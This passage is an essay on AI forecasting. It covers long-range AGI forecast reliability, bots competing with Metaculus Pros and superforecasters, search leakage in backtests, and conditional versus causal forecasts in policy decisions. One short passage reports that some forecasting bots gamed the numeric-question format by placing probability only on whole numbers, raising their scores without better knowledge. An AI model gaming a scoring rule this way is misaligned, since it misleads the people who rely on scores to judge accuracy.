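It is tempting to trust a platform's forecast for 2036 because its forecasts for the coming year have been good. This argument depends on several assumptions:

- The platform is accurate on AI questions a year ahead.
- The people with good records are the ones who make the long-range forecast.
- Accuracy falls slowly as forecasts reach further ahead.
- Methods that work over one year also work over ten.

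The record on AI questions a year ahead is weak evidence that longer-range forecasts will be accurate. Metaculus has beaten simple baselines on its AI questions, mostly by a modest margin, and several groups of forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores. Astral Codex Ten gives a recent example from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

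Anyone can forecast on Metaculus's AGI questions, and the Community Prediction gives no extra weight to past accuracy, so its AGI dates don't come from a group with proven records. Superforecasters do have proven records, but mainly on questions about world politics that resolved within about a year. Someone who is very good at judging whether a ceasefire will last until December may have no special insight into how technology develops over a decade.

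There is little evidence about how quickly accuracy on AI questions falls as the forecast horizon lengthens. Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy between horizons of under a year and about two years, but his estimate is imprecise, and the commissioned questions with horizons of more than six years hadn't resolved when he did his analysis. These data are not enough to estimate how accuracy changes over horizons of up to ten years.

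Astral Codex Ten says research on longer-range forecasts is rare because scientists and gamblers don't want to wait fifty years for results or payouts. The one encouraging exception it mentions is a study of 25-year forecasts.

The best-known study of this kind, published by Tetlock and colleagues in 2023, examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster over time. Expertise can therefore improve some forecasts even 25 years ahead.

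But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly and rarely. Countries seldom acquire nuclear weapons, and a forecaster who knows which ones have money, reactors and enemies can name the likely candidates decades ahead. AI has no comparable list of candidates and no long history of similar events. The study is good evidence that some long-range forecasting is useful, but much weaker evidence that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

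Methods that work over one year can also fail over ten, because small errors compound. Suppose one forecaster expects the computing power used for the largest AI systems to triple every year, and another expects it to quadruple. The second forecast is a third higher than the first after one year, and about 18 times as high, or (4/3)¹⁰, after ten. A year's data might not show which forecaster is right, especially if measurements are rough, so both could have excellent records on one-year questions while making very different forecasts for 2036.

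Astral Codex Ten suggests that for AI, reasoning from one big idea, such as the steady improvement of models with scale, may work better than starting from base rates. The choice matters more over longer periods, because a base rate from decades of slow technological change and a growth curve from the past five years may give similar forecasts for next year but very different ones for 2040.

Platforms are also too young for their own records to show how accurate their long-range forecasts are. Hardly any of Metaculus's ten-year questions about AI can have resolved yet, and errors on questions covering the same decade will be correlated.

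Metaculus's question on weakly general AI offers a test of long-range accuracy, because its spot scores use the forecasts standing on 20 January 2020. If the question resolves in 2027, those forecasts will be more than seven years old. Their median was probably around the middle of the century, which would be more than twenty years too late. This would be only one result, but it would be evidence against relying on a median for AGI because the forecasters are good at shorter-range questions.

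### Substitutes for waiting

Nobody can score a 2050 forecast now, so researchers have suggested other ways to check it. One is to ask forecasters about earlier events that should happen if the forecast is right. Forecasters can then get scores within a year or two, and readers can see whether events are following the path that the long-range forecast assumed.

An earlier event helps test long-range forecasts only if the competing views give it clearly different probabilities. Suppose people who expect AGI by 2035 give a 90% chance to a new benchmark record next year, and people who expect it after 2060 give 80%. If the record is set, the odds in favour of the early date rise by a factor of only 90/80, or 1.125. If the two groups had instead given 60% and 10% to an event that then happened, those odds would rise sixfold. Many popular benchmarks are poor tests because both groups expect scores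 to go up.

FRI's question about eight-hour software tasks may be a better choice. The public's median date was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. If AI reaches an eight-hour time horizon in 2027, all three groups will have been too cautious about a skill that matters for much office work. But AGI in FRI's sense also requires AI to do the work of lawyers, managers and every other non-physical profession at a reasonable cost. A forecaster could therefore accept the miss on software and consistently keep 2050 as the date for AGI.

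In the example with month-long projects, the platform can score the forecaster's 56% for the milestone, but not her claim that the milestone is twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2035. Everything she infers about AGI depends on that claim. Another forecaster might also say 56% but think the milestone has nothing to do with AGI. The two would get the same score but should draw different conclusions. Forecasters can at least record beforehand how they will revise their AGI forecast after each possible result, so that they can't reinterpret an awkward outcome later.

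Short-term accuracy may also be a poor guide to whose view of the distant future is better, as in FRI's 2022 tournament. Short-term questions that researchers choose for their connection to the long-term dispute might be more informative, but they would mainly test the early part of each side's predictions.

Another substitute, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answer. An organiser divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person states a probability of, say, AGI by 2045, and is scored within days on how close they come to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to weigh the same evidence sensibly, their best guess about its median is their own careful estimate, so they have a reason to think hard about a question that may not resolve in their lifetimes.

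The incentive fails when a forecaster disagrees with the people whose answers she has to predict. Suppose she thinks the chance of AGI by 2045 is 50% but knows that the other group consists of sceptics who will probably say 20%. If they do, and the penalty is the squared difference, she gets a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 50% and none for reporting 20%, so the method rewards her for hiding her information. If everyone expects the others to report a familiar number, such as Metaculus's current forecast, they can all score well by repeating it.

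Reciprocal scoring can therefore reduce careless answers, but it can't reveal a mistake that both groups share, and shared mistakes seem to be the main danger in forecasting AI. Two groups that shared the Hypermind forecasters' low expectations for MATH in 2021 would both have received excellent scores. An organiser could test how serious this problem is by using reciprocal scoring on questions due within a year, then checking whether the people who best predicted the other group's forecasts also best predicted the outcomes.

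It is also easy to confuse a forecast of other people's answers with a forecast of the event, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its first LEAP report. The institute's AGI question has a milder form of this problem, because it resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects her colleagues to take five years to recognise AGI should give a date five years later than when she expects it to arrive.

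## AI systems as forecasters on the platforms

An AI forecaster is a program that takes a question, looks for evidence and returns a probability. Nearly all of these programs use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, along with other code that manages the searches and combines the results. In early 2025, Metaculus's Pro Forecasters were clearly more accurate than a team of the best AI forecasters. By the end of 2026, Metaculus could no longer tell which team was better.

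### How an AI forecaster works

Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater describe one system in *AIA Forecaster*. It works in four steps:

1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each one chooses its own news searches and uses the results to decide what to look up next.
2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and a probability, and the system averages the ten probabilities.
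3. A supervisor, which is another language model, looks for points on which the ten drafts disagree, such as how often similar events have happened. It runs more searches to settle them and proposes a new forecast. The system uses the new forecast only if the supervisor rates its confidence as high, and otherwise keeps the average.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. In Bridgewater's example, a model might give 60% when the true chance is 85%. The formula extremizes the forecast with an exponent of about 1.73, so 60% becomes 67% and 85% becomes 95%. The researchers took this exponent from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their test questions.

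The system was tested on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Superforecasters and members of the public had answered the same questions in 2024.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Public, median answer | 0.1451 |
| AI system without search | 0.1230 |
| One draft with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten drafts | 0.1140 |
| Ten drafts with the supervisor | 0.1125 |
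| Superforecasters, median answer | 0.1110 |
| Finished AI system | 0.1076 |

Search and the final formula improved the score most, while the supervisor added little. An earlier design, in which the supervisor read the drafts and gave its own answer, scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outlying drafts.

The AI system did better than the superforecasters only after the final formula was applied to its forecasts, and the formula had not been applied to theirs. Bridgewater's researchers therefore applied it to both. The AI system still did better, even with the exponent that worked best for the superforecasters. But if the two were equally accurate, a gap like the one in the table would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the result doesn't show which was better.

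The system did worse against a busy prediction market. On 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, each forecast at five different dates, it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. Mixing two parts market price with one part AI forecast gave 0.106, so the AI forecasts contained some information that traders had missed.

### Backtests and leaked answers

Most of these results come from backtests, in which an AI system forecasts events that have already happened. Researchers have to keep the system from seeing the outcomes, which is difficult when it can search the web. In one case, researchers asked a search service for information on a company's shares as of July 2024, and it returned the July 2025 share price because it took it from a page with a live price display.

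Bridgewater's team used a language model to look for such leaks and estimated that they affected 1.65% of search results. Removing every suspicious result raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. The detector missed nine of the 25 leaks in a hand-checked sample, but the leaks it caught made so little difference that the missed ones probably don't explain the system's success.

Leaks can matter much more with a different model. When the team ran OpenAI's OSS-120b through the same process, it scored 0.108 on the market questions, which was better than the market and, judged by score alone, would have made it look like the best forecaster in the study. But 17% of the model's searches had revealed something about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

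Live questions avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers yet. In August 2025 the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 on 64 live markets, against 0.111 for the market price. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%. The live test is encouraging, but 64 markets are too few to tell whether the system or the market is more accurate, and no superforecasters took part. Bridgewater's evidence that the system matches superforecasters comes entirely from backtests.

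### Bots against Metaculus's Pro Forecasters

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the platform's three-part programme for comparing people and AI systems on live questions. A leaderboard ranks well-known AI models that all receive the same instructions. In the bot tournaments, developers enter their own systems and compete for $175,000 a year. Pro Forecasters answer some of the tournament questions to provide a human standard.

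For the spring 2026 comparison, ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through good luck on the 99. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus took the median of each team's probabilities.

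The bot team's score on a question is a peer score calculated against the Pros alone. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example, 41% when the Pros gave 50%. The table combines figures from Metaculus with the summer result from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
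|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

(The summer interval is a calculation from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.)

In May 2026, Metaculus reported that the Pros had won every comparison so far. The spring results, published in September, showed that most of the gap had closed. Weighting the spring and summer scores by their precision gives an average of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. The two teams are close, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. Wilson, who runs these analyses at Metaculus, says the summer sample is too small to confirm that the Pros were really ahead.

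Individual Pros have kept more of their lead over the bots than the Pro team has. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot, yet the Pro and bot teams nearly tied. One explanation is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already reflected much of what the others knew. The bots worked separately, so averaging their forecasts could cancel more of their mistakes. In summer, only four Pros outscored every individual bot.

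Better harnesses, the software built around a model, seem to have helped the bots. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which run a news search and a fixed prompt. The best of them came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. More reasoning by the model also helps. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the one that reasoned more won every time.

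Some bots gained points by exploiting the format of numeric questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. They put all their probability on whole numbers and none in between, which raised their scores without better knowledge of the subject. People can't easily draw such a curve by hand. Metaculus changed the format of the affected questions when it found them.

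In February, Metaculus projected that AI models would overtake its Community Prediction by April 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, they were still slightly behind in May. This projection and the one that AI will pass the Pros by mid-2027 both come from the leaderboard of models with standard instructions, so the better results of specialised bots don't contradict either.

### FRI's finding of parity

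FRI announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Each round of this test has 500 questions, half of them "dataset" questions that software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. New rounds appear regularly, and AI systems forecast before the answers are known.

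In the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system came from the company Cassi AI. FRI couldn't distinguish the accuracy of this system, or of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, from that of the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for AI. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above them in preliminary results. These questions suit computers because answering them well involves looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before.

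The comparison has much less data from humans than from AI systems. *The copier line*, an analysis by a pseudonymous forum user, explains that 39 superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Cassi's system answered different, later questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for question difficulty to compare the two. FRI acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

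Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, rejects the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. This is a fair criticism, since the Good Judgment Project found that teams did better than individuals. FRI's result covers superforecasters' separate answers to a set of questions in 2024, and a team working today might well do better. But Metaculus's Pros worked as a team on current questions, and the bots nearly matched them too.

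Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* calculates that submitting the price would score about 70.9 out of 100 on the market questions, where always answering 50% scores about 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged.

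But copying market prices can't explain why Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, because the superforecasters had seen the prices too. Bridgewater's system doesn't seem to depend on prices either. In a backtest on 76 market questions, with the market sites blocked, it scored 0.085 against 0.096 for the market price.

Plain language models may add little information to market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, an unreviewed preprint from June 2026, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It reports that larger models didn't add more information to the price, while the superforecasters added much more than any model. Like other such comparisons, this one is weakened by relying on a single human round. Specialised systems, which search widely and combine many drafts, could also add information where a plain model doesn't.

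### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

FRI tested the hypothesis that each AI system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time. FRI therefore had no good reason to reject equality, but this doesn't show that the two are equal, because a small or noisy sample can hide a real difference.

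On market questions, Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better, which puts Cassi ahead by about 0.005. Each margin has a 95% interval about 0.034 wide, and the two margins come from different questions, so the interval for the difference between them runs from roughly −0.02 to +0.03. Cassi's system could be much better than the superforecasters, or it could be worse by more than their 0.017 advantage over the market.

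Showing that two forecasters are equally good for practical purposes requires deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, then showing that the true difference is probably smaller. If the smallest gap that matters in Metaculus's comparison is 5 points, which means giving about 5% less probability to the outcome, then the spring interval, from −4.9 to 2.4, just fits inside that limit and the summer interval doesn't. This is only an illustration, because Metaculus didn't set such a limit in advance. Still, Metaculus's evidence for parity is stronger than ForecastBench's because both teams answered the same live questions.

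FRI says its results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. Astral Codex Ten went further in November, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. "Equal" seems about right for specialised systems and short deadlines, but "beat" needs more evidence.

There is also disagreement about whether AI can get much better at forecasting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of predictions of superhuman AI, argue that trained people already forecast geopolitical events almost as accurately as possible, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. On this view, bots would catch up with the best human forecasters and then stop improving. A few more seasons of FutureEval should help test this, since a bot team that kept improving would soon beat the Pros by a clear margin.

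### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen had come third. Forecasters on Metaculus had given AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times. The bot beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests strong forecasting no longer requires a large organisation, though luck plays a big part in a contest with about fifty questions. Preseen did well in the spring, but the same bot was in 40th place partway through the summer.

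The Cup is also not a controlled comparison. The best human forecasters may not have entered, and many of those who did use AI for research. Scores depend on how long a good forecast stands, which favours software that can check the news at any hour. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, although they sometimes misapply probability, rely too much on their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

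I think the Cup adds a little evidence for parity. The bots did well in both the spring and summer Cups, which makes luck alone a less likely explanation. Metaculus's comparison with the Pros is better evidence because it controls who forecasts, when, and on what.

### What changes for the platforms

The most immediate change AI systems bring is lower cost. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and needs about ten minutes. At that price, a platform could afford AI forecasts on thousands of questions that attract few people. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, though this agreement doesn't show that any of the forecasts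 is right.

Some organisations already publish AI forecasts next to human ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Metaculus has an AI forecasting tool, Autocast, and plans to post AI forecasts on every question of the 2027 ACX contest. To learn what people can add, Metaculus could hide the AI forecasts until entrants have given their own.

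Adding bots doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more varied, because the bots may use the same model. In Metaculus's survey of spring bot makers, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model, and nine used GPT-5.4. If that model is wrong about a subject, most of the leading bots may repeat the error. The maker of one open-source bot includes xAI's Grok because its errors are less like those of the other models.

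Another problem with large groups of bots is that many of them forecast poorly. In summer the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, but all 274 together scored −12.1. A platform that includes AI in its aggregate therefore has to select bots by their track records and check that they don't all depend on the same model.

AI systems also trade on prediction markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. That result was picked from a great many traders, so it isn't a good measure of what AI traders usually earn. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September. Profits depend on speed as well as accuracy, and a program can check hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours to find and study one wrong price.

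Such trading should make prices more accurate at first, by correcting obvious mistakes. The Preseen developer said he couldn't repeat his gains because his system had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing with it. But it also makes prices a less independent check on AI forecasts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system did about as well as the market on US interest-rate decisions, and the system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. If programs base their forecasts on prices that their own trades have moved, their agreement with the market is no longer strong evidence that either is right.

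### Forecasts about AI itself

Headline scores on general questions combine all subjects, so they don't show how well AI systems forecast AI progress. The few results by subject cover other fields. Preseen's bot beat every human entrant in a Metaculus contest on finance, and Astral Codex Ten guessed in July that AI was slightly better than the best people at forecasting finance and slightly worse on every other subject.

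FutureEval's questions include AI as one of 17 categories, but the Pros answered only 99 questions in spring. If ten of those were about AI and varied as much as the rest, the bots' score on them would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Some questions on AI also require little knowledge of the technology. For example, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file papers for a stock-market listing by mid-March, and whether the US government would classify Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A bot that follows business and political news could do well on these questions and still be poor at predicting benchmark scores.

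AI systems may do well on benchmark questions with short deadlines because they can quickly collect the latest scores, look up release dates and calculate the trend, much as they do for ForecastBench's dataset questions. But a language model's training data end months before anyone uses it, and AI can change a great deal in that time. Even if the model finds the new scores through search, it may still underestimate how fast they are rising.

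Metaculus's standard prompt can make this worse by telling its bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions, and about two-thirds of the Yes or No questions in the spring tournament resolved No. But a similar habit probably led superforecasters to underestimate AI progress in FRI's 2022 tournament, and a bot that follows the advice too closely could make the same mistake.

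Questions about the distant future of AI are harder still to judge. Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, with checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He didn't accept these numbers, partly because AI specialists have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He also admitted that he was rejecting the first AI forecast that seriously challenged his own views. Neither system has a record on questions like this one, and both may rely on similar models, so their agreement should be given little weight.

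Metaculus could test shorter-range skill by collecting the AI questions from every FutureEval season and scoring the bots, the Pros and a simple trend line on them separately. If the scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, about 145 questions would reduce the margin of error to 3 points. Questions on benchmarks and investment should have their own scores, because a good result on company news could otherwise hide a poor one on the technology.

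## Conditional forecasts and their use in decisions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of a serious AI incident in 2029 if Congress passes an AI safety law by 2028. This forecast can mislead policymakers who are deciding whether to support the law, because it only describes how the law and incidents are correlated, which can be quite different from the law's effect on incidents.

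*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three probabilities. P(Y) is the overall chance of Y. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y in the futures where X happens, for whatever reason. P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. Someone deciding whether to do X needs this last probability, which is a causal forecast.

### A useful law that looks harmful

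Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of serious AI incidents next year. She thinks Congress has an 80% chance of passing a safety law if they happen and a 20% chance if they don't. She also sees early incidents as a sign of more to come. Without the law, she puts the chance of later incidents at 60% if there were early ones and 20% if there weren't. She believes the law would lower either figure by 10 percentage points. The table applies her beliefs to 100 possible futures.

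| | Futures with the law | Of these, with later incidents | Futures without the law | Of these, with later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early incidents | 40 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| No early incidents | 10 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

She believes the law prevents incidents, but her honest conditional forecasts of an incident are 42% with the law and 28% without it. The law appears to make incidents much more likely because it mostly passes in futures that were already dangerous.

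To get the causal forecast, she has to weight each row by how likely it is, not by how often the law passes in it. If z stands for whether early incidents happen, the formula is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(z) × P(Y | X, z)

This gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% with the law, and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% without it.

A decision can also reveal what the people making it are like or what they know. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes a play-money market that gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other prices put the overall chance of a launch at 6% and of a declaration at 5%, which implies a (0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18)/0.95, or 5.4%, chance of a launch if NATO did not declare one. The difference might have arisen because the no-fly zone itself was dangerous, or because leaders bold enough to declare one might also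 have taken other risks. If a government ordered a pause in AI training, forecasters might likewise raise their estimates of the chance of a disaster, because officials had probably seen something alarming.

### Refunds and low participation

In a prediction market, a conditional bet counts only if the condition is met. For example, someone might pay 40 cents for a Yes share on whether incidents will occur after Congress passes a law. If Congress doesn't pass it, the buyer gets the 40 cents back. Forecasting polls void the question if the condition isn't met.

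The refund makes these questions unattractive to traders. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* gives the example of a trader who thinks a 50-cent share is worth 80 cents, on a question about 2030 whose condition has an even chance of being met. The trader expects a 60% gain if the condition is met, or 30% overall. Over five years that is about 5.4% a year, not much more than the 4% from a savings account. If the condition had only a 10% chance, as a strict AI treaty might, the expected return would be about 1.2% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, exchanges also find refunds a nuisance, and sports bets attract more customers. SciCast's traders made few conditional forecasts even though they used points instead of money.

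### Decisions based on market prices

Robin Hanson, who designed the market maker that SciCast used, has proposed that organisations use conditional markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. Voters would choose the outcome they want, traders would bet on that outcome under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the best price. One might hope that this would end the confusion between conditional and causal forecasts, since the price would determine the choice.

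*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by Dynomight, uses two coins to argue that a conditional market can put a higher price on the worse option. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 a share if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. If traders expect to learn which way coin B lands before the market closes, they should pay almost $1 for it. Either it always lands heads and they get $1, or its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead, and they get their money back. When a Manifold user ran this market, coin B rose to 90%, although coin A was more likely to land heads on the information available.

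In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are badly biased but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before somebody decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the timing of a decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, he would open a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

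Hanson's solution would work in the safety law example. Traders who bet just before the vote would already know whether early incidents had happened. If they had, traders would estimate the risk at 50% with the law and 60% without it. If they hadn't, the estimates would be 10% and 20%. The law would look helpful in both cases. But the bias would return if legislators had warnings that traders didn't know about. The solution therefore suits a company board better than a parliament, since a board can control the timing and let its own staff trade.

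### Random decisions and other repairs

Another solution is to make some decisions at random. In Dynomight's version, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and she decides however she likes, using the market prices as a guide. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she chooses by tossing a coin. The coin toss doesn't depend on hidden factors that might also affect the outcome, so traders have to forecast the effects of each option.

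The general method is to divide the payoff on an option by its chance of selection. If a funder of AI safety research has a 10% chance of backing a weak-looking project, bets on it pay ten times as much when the funder backs it, so the expected payoff stays the same. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that forecasters can then report honestly without knowing the decision rule, provided they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out a drawback: the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that forecasters expect to do worse. Very unlikely options also require very large payouts.

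Parliaments will not decide AI laws at random, but an agency could randomise smaller choices, such as which companies it audits first. Hanson has also suggested bets that count only if an election is nearly tied, because the winner then depends largely on luck. However, a very close result can itself have effects, such as unrest.

Forecasters can instead ask about each combination of circumstances separately, as in the table. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for AI systems. At least one company tries something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works. The circumstances have to be causes of the decision rather than results of it. For example, if the law prevents incidents by delaying risky models, comparing only futures with the same number of risky models would hide its benefit.

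### How AI systems handle conditions

Around the end of 2025, FRI tested AI forecasters on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten, which reports the test, says the systems seemed to misunderstand the concept. FRI doesn't appear to have published the figures, so the size of the gap is unclear. The experts who discussed it with Astral Codex Ten expected AI to improve gradually. They still considered it worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, although it has roughly caught up on ordinary ones. A new benchmark is in preparation.

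Part of that work uses Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. Researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing and continue playing to observe the effect of a decision, which is rarely possible in the real world. Lee and colleagues at FRI tried two changes: giving a civilisation 500 gold and making it a republic. Each of nine AI models made somewhat better forecasts, on average, when told about the change. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the unchanged game and 0.360 after the switch to a republic, which is worse than always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations rather than a full test.

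Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test in the same game with eleven models and eleven kinds of change. A score of 1 means the predicted effect was exactly right, and 0 is what a forecaster would get by always predicting no effect. If a change adds four cities and a model predicts ten, the error is six and the score is 1 − 6/4, or −0.5. In the main setting every model scored below zero, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but their estimates of its size were far off. The models also revised their forecasts about as much after placebo changes, which had almost no effect on the game, as they did after real ones.

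Information about how the game works helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 with software tools and a manual of the game's rules and patterns. Randomness in the game limits even a perfect forecaster to about +0.39. Nobody has a comparable manual for the effects of AI policy. A user can probably learn something from an AI system about whether a policy would raise or lower a risk, but should distrust its estimate of the size of the change.

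Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' advice helped another AI system play the game. Plans that drew on advice from Sol and Opus 5 improved the player's score. Plans that drew on advice from Kimi K3 appeared to lower it, even though Kimi was the best of the three at ordinary forecasts. This is a small study of a game, but it suggests that accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to which models give useful advice.

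### From a published forecast to a decision

Some platforms produce AI forecasts for specific readers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collects forecasts for US policymakers, and Metaculus ran a tournament on Chinese AI chips for a policy institute. These projects show that people close to policy wanted the forecasts and presumably read them, but not that anyone acted differently as a result. A citation in an official report is also weak evidence of influence, because the report's writers may have cited the forecast to support a view they already held.

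Better evidence would be a memo showing that officials changed a draft export rule because of a forecast. Governments rarely publish such documents, so forecasts could have influenced some decisions without outsiders knowing.

Still, there are good reasons to doubt that the influence is large. Astral Codex Ten, which had predicted that accurate markets would revolutionise society, admitted in early 2026 that this hadn't happened. Traders had bet $6 million on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of that month and put the chance at 20%. News articles about the protests in Iran didn't mention this forecast, although most readers would first want to know how likely he was to lose power.

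One possible explanation is that a more accurate probability seldom changes the best choice. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to prevent a $10 million loss. It should do so whenever the chance of the loss is above 10%, so revising a forecast from 20% to 40% would not change its decision.

Platforms also tend to ask questions that are of little use to decision-makers. A minister might want to know whether selling chips to China would help it win the AI race, which is a causal question with a distant and disputed answer. Prediction markets instead have questions about which company will lead a ranking in December. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better questions by interviewing experts between May 2022 and October 2023. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. By their estimates,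 the average new question due in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two platforms. If informativeness means the expected squared change in a forecast, that corresponds to changes about three times as large. The result supports the criticism of existing questions, but it depends on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds.

A minister may be unable to use a forecast even if the question is good. Forecasters have little reason to explain their numbers, so she may see 30% without knowing which argument would raise it to 60%. She can look up the platform's record, but it mostly covers other subjects and shorter periods. If she has to defend her decision in public, it may be reasonable for her to ignore the forecast.

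### What cheap AI forecasts could change

Supporters of AI forecasting reply that most of these problems come from depending on a human crowd. Users can now get a cheap forecast on their own question, read the reasoning, and ask again with different assumptions. No one needs a refund if the condition isn't met. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, customers can ask what will happen if a given condition holds, or request a causal forecast for each option in a decision they control.

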